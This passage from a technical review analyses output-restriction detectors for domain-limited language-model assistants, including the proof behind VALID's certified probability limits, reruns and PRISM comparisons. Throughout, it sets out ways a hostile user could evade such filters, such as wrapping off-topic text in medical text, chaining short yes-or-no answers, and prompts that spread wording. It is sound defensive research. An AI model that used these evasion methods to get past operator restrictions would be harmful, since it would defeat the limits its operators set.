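The test should compare a single likelihood with a plain nearest-neighbour distance, and a likelihood ratio with a method that also uses a second corpus, such as FLatS. All the detectors should have the same domain corpus and either the same out-of-domain examples or none. To equalise pretraining, researchers could take both scores from one base model, using its internal vectors for embeddings and its token probabilities for likelihoods. But the best embedding models have special training that such a model lacks, so a second comparison should use the best model for each method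 within the same computing budget.

Researchers should set every threshold using in-domain outputs excluded from the final test, then compare the true rejection rates at the same false rejection rate, such as 1%. They should report these rates for each of the four groups, because an average can hide the fact that a detector rejects most plain-English medical advice. Measuring low error rates also requires large samples. With 1,000 in-domain outputs, a measured false rejection rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. Researchers would need roughly 2,300 in-domain outputs for each detector to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate, or perhaps fewer if both detectors score the same outputs.

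## What each method can guarantee against hostile prompts

The accuracy figures so far come from prompts that researchers chose. A hostile user can keep trying other prompts until one works, so a detector that catches 99% of off-topic outputs in a test might catch a much smaller share of those the user obtains. Some operators therefore want a certificate, a proven upper limit on the probability that the system returns a given output, whatever the prompt.

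Emde and colleagues prove such a limit for a system that uses likelihood ratios. The embedding studies described so far include no such proof, although a simple version is easy to prove.

### How VALID works

Emde and colleagues call their system VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal). It consists of the general model $L$, the guide model $G$, a limit of $k$ bits per token and a maximum number of draws $T$. For each prompt $x$:

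1. The general model draws an output $y$ of $N$ tokens.
2. The software computes $\log_2 L(y \mid x)$, which uses the prompt, and $\log_2 G(y)$, which doesn't.
3. If the first exceeds the second by at most $kN$, the system returns $y$ and stops.
4. Otherwise the general model draws again. After $T$ rejections, the system returns the word "Abstained".

An operator could get similar protection by letting the guide answer users directly, since a model trained only on medical text can hardly give tax advice, but the guide would be a poor medical assistant. Emde and colleagues measured this gap on an artificial task, sorting strings of characters. A small model trained only on sorting integers got 60% to 67% of the sequences right, while a larger model trained on several tasks of this kind got 91% to 93%.

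### Why the limit holds for every prompt

Let $M$ be the whole system and $\phi$ the probability that it rejects a single draw for prompt $x$. The system returns $y$ on draw $t$ only if it has rejected the first $t-1$ draws, then draws $y$ and accepts it. So

$$M(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \phi^{\,t-1}\, L(y \mid x)\, a(y, x)$$

where $a(y,x)$ is 1 if the test in step 3 accepts $y$ for this prompt and 0 if it doesn't.

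If $a(y,x)$ is 0, the system never returns $y$ and any limit holds. If it is 1, then $\log_2 L(y \mid x) - \log_2 G(y) \le kN$, which rearranges to $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$. Since $\phi^{\,t-1}$ can't exceed 1, each of the $T$ terms is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, and therefore

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the limit covers attacks nobody has invented yet. It also holds for a badly trained guide, though the limits may then be useless. The proof assumes that $L(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the system draws $y$. If the operator changes the sampling settings, for example to make the model's wording less varied, the software has to compute $L$ with the same settings.

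Take $k = 2$, $N = 20$ and $T = 1$, so that $2^{kN} = 2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$.

| Output | Guide's probability per token | $G(y)$ | Limit on $M(y \mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 0.01 | $10^{-40}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-28}$ |
| Medical | 0.05 | $9.5 \times 10^{-27}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-14}$ |

Any exact wording of a 20-token answer is improbable, so the medical limit is less strict than its low value suggests. If the general model gives each token a probability of 0.1, each output has a likelihood of $10^{-20}$. The system accepts the medical output because this likelihood is below the medical limit, and rejects the off-topic output because it is far above the off-topic limit.

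VALID rejects a text every time once $L(y \mid x)$ passes the limit, so it defeats the usual attack, which is to find a prompt that makes the forbidden text as likely as possible. Emde and colleagues give the example of "The cow drinks milk". A model will almost certainly produce this sentence when told to repeat it, but could give many other answers when asked which animal drinks milk. If the system rejects the sentence in answer to one prompt, the attacker has to find another prompt that makes it less likely. With a single draw, the best possible attack brings the likelihood exactly to the limit, and the attacker has to find that point without seeing the guide's scores.

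Extra draws help the attacker a little. If the system rejects 90% of draws for some prompt and $T = 5$, each acceptable output is 4.1 times as likely as it would be with one draw. The factor $T$ in the limit accounts for this increase.

### What a certificate costs

If $\bar g$ is the guide's average probability per token (the geometric mean), the limit is $T(2^k \bar g)^N$. It shrinks with length only when $\bar g$ is below $2^{-k}$, which is 0.25 for $k = 2$ and about 0.025 for $k = 5.35$. Above that threshold, the limit exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

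Emde and colleagues got their 99% true and 1% false rejection rates with the second threshold, $k = 5.35$, but its guarantee is much weaker. For the off-topic text in the table, raising $k$ from 2 to 5.35 raises the limit from about $10^{-28}$ to $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$. With 10 tokens instead of 20, the limit would rise further, to $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$.

At $k = 5.35$, the median limit on the off-topic test answers was 19 orders of magnitude below the general model's likelihood for the same answer. With a stricter $k$ that rejected 10% of medical answers, the median gap was 24 orders of magnitude, and 99% of the off-topic answers had a gap of at least 6 orders. These gaps understate the improvement because Emde and colleagues measured the general model's likelihood with ordinary questions as prompts, and a hostile prompt could raise it much further.

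An operator would more likely start from a limit $\varepsilon$ and ask what it costs. Given a sample $D$ of off-topic texts, the operator then chooses $k$ so that

$$\max_{y \in D}\; 2^{kN}\, T\, G(y) = \varepsilon$$

The off-topic text with the highest limit therefore determines $k$ for the whole system. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the medical system had a false rejection rate of 15%.

Emde and colleagues measured accuracy under a certificate on PubMedQA using the same rule as for the medical MMLU questions. A question counts as correct only if the general model picks the right answer (yes, no or maybe) and the system accepts the reference long answer. Zhang, Qian and colleagues repeated the test with VALID and with the four versions of PRISM.

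| System | No certificate | $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ | $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, reported by Emde and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, rerun by Zhang, Qian and colleagues | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM, negative preference | 72.5% | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| PRISM, direct preference | 72.5% | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| PRISM, binary classification | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

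In the original test, VALID kept 91% of the correct answers at $10^{-5}$ and 65% at $10^{-10}$. In the rerun, it kept 44% at $10^{-5}$ and almost none at $10^{-10}$.

### Why the rerun of VALID did so much worse

Zhang, Qian and colleagues used the guide that Emde and colleagues had released, so the guide doesn't explain the difference. The general model's medical knowledge doesn't explain it either, because the scores without a certificate are nearly equal.

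The off-topic sample is the most likely cause. Emde and colleagues used only filtered SQuAD answers of at least 10 tokens. Zhang, Qian and colleagues added ChatGPT and synthetic conversations to their main test set. They don't say which off-topic texts set the limit in the benchmark, but if they used this mixture, one awkward text would have been enough to ruin VALID's score.

A very short reply would do it. Solving the equation above for $k$ with $T = 1$ gives

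$$k = \frac{\log_2 \varepsilon}{N} - \log_2 \bar g$$

where $N$ and $\bar g$ belong to the off-topic text with the highest limit. The two texts below are invented.

| Off-topic text that decides $k$ | $k$ for $10^{-5}$ | $k$ for $10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, guide probability 0.01 each | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 4 tokens, guide probability 0.05 each | 0.2 | -4.0 |

With the longer text, tightening the certificate barely changes $k$. With the short reply, $k$ becomes negative, so the system accepts an output only if the guide assigns it a much higher probability than the general model does, and it rejects almost everything. The rerun shows a similar collapse. Zhang, Qian and colleagues mention a 10-token minimum for SQuAD but not for the ChatGPT conversations. They also describe no filter for medical content in those conversations, and a stray medical answer could instead have a high limit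 because the guide predicts it well.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they used real conversations from LMSYS-Chat as the off-topic text, VALID's false rejection rate was above 50% for every limit below 1, compared with the 15% that Emde and colleagues report at a limit of $10^{-5}$ with SQuAD. The general models may also have differed. Zhang, Qian and colleagues describe theirs as Llama-3-8B in one place and as its instruction-tuned version in another, and the two would assign different likelihoods to the same answer. VALID's false rejection rate depends on the off-topic texts that the certificate has to cover, so an operator can't take either set of figures as its true rate.

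In the table, PRISM with gradient ascent does about as well as VALID did originally. The classifier loses one question in a thousand, which seems implausibly good. Its score isn't a probability, but the proof doesn't require $G$ to add up to 1 over all texts. The proof works for any positive function of the output alone, so the operator can get a valid limit by turning the classifier's score into such a function. The size of the limit then depends on the scale of the score. If the classifier gives every off-topic text in the sample an extreme score, the operator can prove almost any limit for those texts.

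The benchmark also overstates how well all these systems perform because it checks the reference answers instead of the general model's own answers. The classifier wrongly rejected 8.6% of the general model's answers.

### From one output to all forbidden outputs

A certificate limits the probability of one exact text. But an operator who wants to prevent tax-fraud advice doesn't care which words the advice uses. For the set $F$ of all forbidden outputs, the proof gives

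$$\sum_{y \in F} M(y \mid x) \le \sum_{y \in F} 2^{kN}\, T\, G(y)$$

Emde and colleagues point out that nobody can compute this sum, because the set is too large and has no exact description. They report the largest single limit instead.

The two can differ enormously. In the worked example, each off-topic text of 20 tokens has a limit of $1.1 \times 10^{-28}$. Suppose each of the 20 positions has 25 interchangeable tokens, and the guide assigns them all the same low probability. There are then $25^{20} = 9.1 \times 10^{27}$ rewordings, and their limits add up to exactly 1, which doesn't restrict the probability that the system will produce one of them.

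When $T = 1$, the total reaches 1 if there are $1/(2^k \bar g)$ choices per token, whatever the length. With a guide probability of 0.01, that is 25 choices for $k = 2$ but only about 2.5 for $k = 5.35$. Fluent English doesn't allow 25 free choices at every word, but the forbidden set also contains every other plan for tax fraud and texts on every other forbidden subject. If texts only just meet a limit of $10^{-10}$, 34 places with two options each are enough to bring the total above 1, which makes it meaningless.

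As an example, Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about $10^{-9}$ for a system that handles 10 requests per second and whose operator can tolerate one response from the off-topic sample per year. A year has about 320 million requests, so this limit meets that target for any one text. If the sample had 5,000 texts that all just met the limit, however, the proof would allow up to 1,600 such responses a year. Most texts have limits far below the worst one, so the real total would be lower, but the certificate as stated doesn't include those lower limits.

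A meaningless total doesn't mean an attack will succeed. For the system to produce off-topic text often, the general model has to spread its probability over many wordings, keeping each one below that wording's limit. With $k = 2$ and a guide probability of 0.01 per token, the general model can give each token a probability of at most 0.04 on average, as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. That much uncertainty is unusual for a capable model writing coherent text. With $k = 5.35$, the maximum is 0.41, which is ordinary. The protection then depends on the guide giving real off-topic text much less than 0.01 per token. The 99% true rejection rate suggests it usually does, but that rate was measured on the datasets' own questions and answers. Neither group reports testing prompts designed to make the general model vary its wording.

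If $G(F_N)$ is the probability that the guide itself writes some forbidden text of length $N$, the system's total probability of writing one is at most $2^{kN}\, T\, G(F_N)$. With $k = 2$ and $N = 20$, this bound is useful only if $G(F_N)$ is well below $10^{-12}$. Checking that by sampling from the guide would require more than a trillion samples.

A fixed limit of $K$ bits for outputs of any length would cap the total at $2^K\, T\, G(F)$. If $K = 20$ and the guide produces something forbidden once in a billion outputs, that cap is about one in a thousand. But a fixed limit rejects long medical answers, so VALID scales the limit with length. This makes the detector usable, but the total no longer has a practical guarantee.

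### What a finite sample can show

Since nobody can list every forbidden output, the operator computes the certificate on a sample of them. On their project page, Emde and colleagues describe the $10^{-10}$ certificate as holding "on a finite set of out-of-domain responses".

A certificate for a finite sample can be almost worthless. An operator could store 5,000 off-topic answers and block exact copies of them. Each of those answers would then have a limit of 0 for every prompt, with practically no false rejections. But the system would still give the same answers in different words. VALID's certificate is more informative because its guide never trained on the off-topic sample, which is used only to set $k$. PRISM trains on other texts from the same sources as its main test set, so its certified figures are weaker evidence about unfamiliar subjects, though it also detected off-topic text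 well in two collections it hadn't trained on.

If the operator sets $k$ with 5,000 randomly chosen off-topic texts, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.06% of similar texts have a higher limit. This is less reassuring against an attacker, who looks for the exceptions instead of choosing texts at random, because 0.06% of all off-topic texts is still a vast number.

The guide assigned such high likelihoods to some repetitive newsgroup texts that Emde and colleagues excluded the top 0.01% of likelihoods when reporting the maximum for that test. They argue that these texts are meaningless and don't indicate misuse. This is reasonable, but the reported maximum no longer covers the whole sample.

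Outputs that mix subjects are a more serious exception. At $k = 5.35$, an off-topic passage of 20 tokens, each with a guide probability of 0.01, has a limit of $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$. Surrounding it with 26 tokens of medical text, each with a guide probability of 0.05, raises the limit for the whole output above 1. At $k = 2$, the medical text would lower the limit instead. Emde and colleagues acknowledge a related attack, where the user gets the general model to copy text that the guide rates highly. They reply that the attacker learns only whether the system accepted an output. This makes the attacker's search harder, but a certificate is supposed to hold however well the attacker searches.

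### What embeddings can guarantee

Neither group considers a certificate for embedding detectors, so the argument here is an extension of their proof and not a published result.

Suppose a detector embeds only the finished output and rejects it if its distance from the corpus is above a threshold. Whether it accepts $y$ then doesn't depend on the prompt at all. In the proof, $a(y,x)$ becomes $a(y)$, and

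$$M(y \mid x) \le \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the detector rejects } y \\ 1 & \text{if it accepts } y \end{cases}$$

This guarantee holds for every prompt, requires no token probabilities, and is stronger than VALID's limit for every output the detector rejects. It also solves the problem of probabilities adding up across rewordings. If the encoder places all $9.1 \times 10^{27}$ versions of a text too far from the corpus, their total probability is 0.

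For accepted outputs, embedding similarity gives a probability limit of 1, which offers no protection. If an attacker finds a forbidden text that the encoder places near the corpus, a prompt that tells the general model to repeat it can succeed almost every time. VALID would still limit the probability of that text to $2^{kN}\, T\, G(y)$. Such texts could be common when the forbidden subjects are close to the domain. At a false rejection rate of 5%, the nearest-neighbour detector that Uppaal and colleagues tested without fine-tuning accepted 84.5% of news from categories outside the domain.

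A detector that rejects outputs when $G(y)$ alone is too low has the same all-or-nothing limits. VALID's limits between 0 and 1 come from the comparison with $L(y \mid x)$, and an embedding score could take the guide's place in that comparison. The system could accept $y$ only if

$$\log_2 L(y \mid x) \le \lambda N\,\big(\tau - d(y)\big)$$

where $d(y)$ is the distance to the corpus, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the limit tightens with distance. By the same proof, $M(y \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{\lambda N(\tau - d(y))}$. The table applies this to the three medical-assistant outputs from the small two-dimensional corpus, with their second-nearest-neighbour distances, $\tau = 1$, $T = 1$ and a length of 20 tokens each.

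| Output | Distance | Limit with $\lambda = 2$ | Limit with $\lambda = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose note (in-domain) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recipe (out-of-domain) | 2.24 | $1.3 \times 10^{-15}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-30}$ |
| Price list (out-of-domain) | 3 | $8.3 \times 10^{-25}$ | $6.8 \times 10^{-49}$ |

These limits are as valid as VALID's and look as strong, but doubling $\lambda$ squares them without making the encoder any better at recognising recipes. A larger $\lambda$ also causes more false rejections. For example, a friendly but sound answer about headaches at distance 1.5 is accepted with $\lambda = 2$ if the general model gives its tokens an average probability of 0.5 or less, but with $\lambda = 4$ only if the average is 0.25 or less. As $\lambda$ grows, the rule approaches the simple filter, whose limits are 0 and 1.

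How useful the limits would be therefore depends on how many good answers the system has to reject to reach a given limit on new off-topic text. Researchers could measure this for a guide and an encoder on the same data. The guide has one theoretical advantage. Its probabilities add up to 1, so its own chance of writing a forbidden output can be used to limit the total over all such outputs. Distances don't have this property, so the graded version gives no comparable limit on the total.

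An operator could also run an embedding filter and VALID together. The lower of the two limits would then apply to each output, and the false rejection rate would be at most the sum of the two methods' rates for the same number of draws.

These guarantees require embeddings that depend only on the output. The vectors that Ren and colleagues take from inside the general model don't qualify, because a hostile prompt could change them without changing the output. An operator who wants a guarantee needs a separate encoder that reads only the output.

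### Outputs judged without their questions

Both kinds of guarantee depend on ignoring the prompt, so neither can distinguish "Once a year" as an answer about tax reports from the same answer about showers. A tax assistant's guide should assign these words a fairly high probability, and an encoder should place them near similar answers in the corpus. Because the answer is also very short, VALID's limit for it would be high or above 1.

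The certified results provide little evidence about such cases because Emde and colleagues excluded answers of fewer than 10 tokens. They expect modern assistants to write longer answers, but a hostile user can ask for short ones. A user could extract off-topic information by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, even if each output is acceptable on its own.

Giving the guide the prompt would help with ordinary users but weaken the guarantee. The limit would become $2^{kN}\, T\, G(y \mid x)$, and an attacker could look for a prompt that raises $G(y \mid x)$. The operator would need to know its highest value over all possible prompts, which is the same problem that made the general model impossible to certify. Embedding the question and answer together has a similar flaw, because the attacker writes part of the encoder's input.

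Emde and colleagues suggest training the assistant to name the subject in its answer. Zhang, Qian and colleagues regard this as only a partial fix, and they leave a certificate that takes account of the prompt to future work. The proof doesn't guarantee that the general model will follow its training when a hostile prompt tells it to leave the subject out. The operator could instead have the system reject any answer that doesn't name its subject, but this would also reject many short answers that users would have been happy with.
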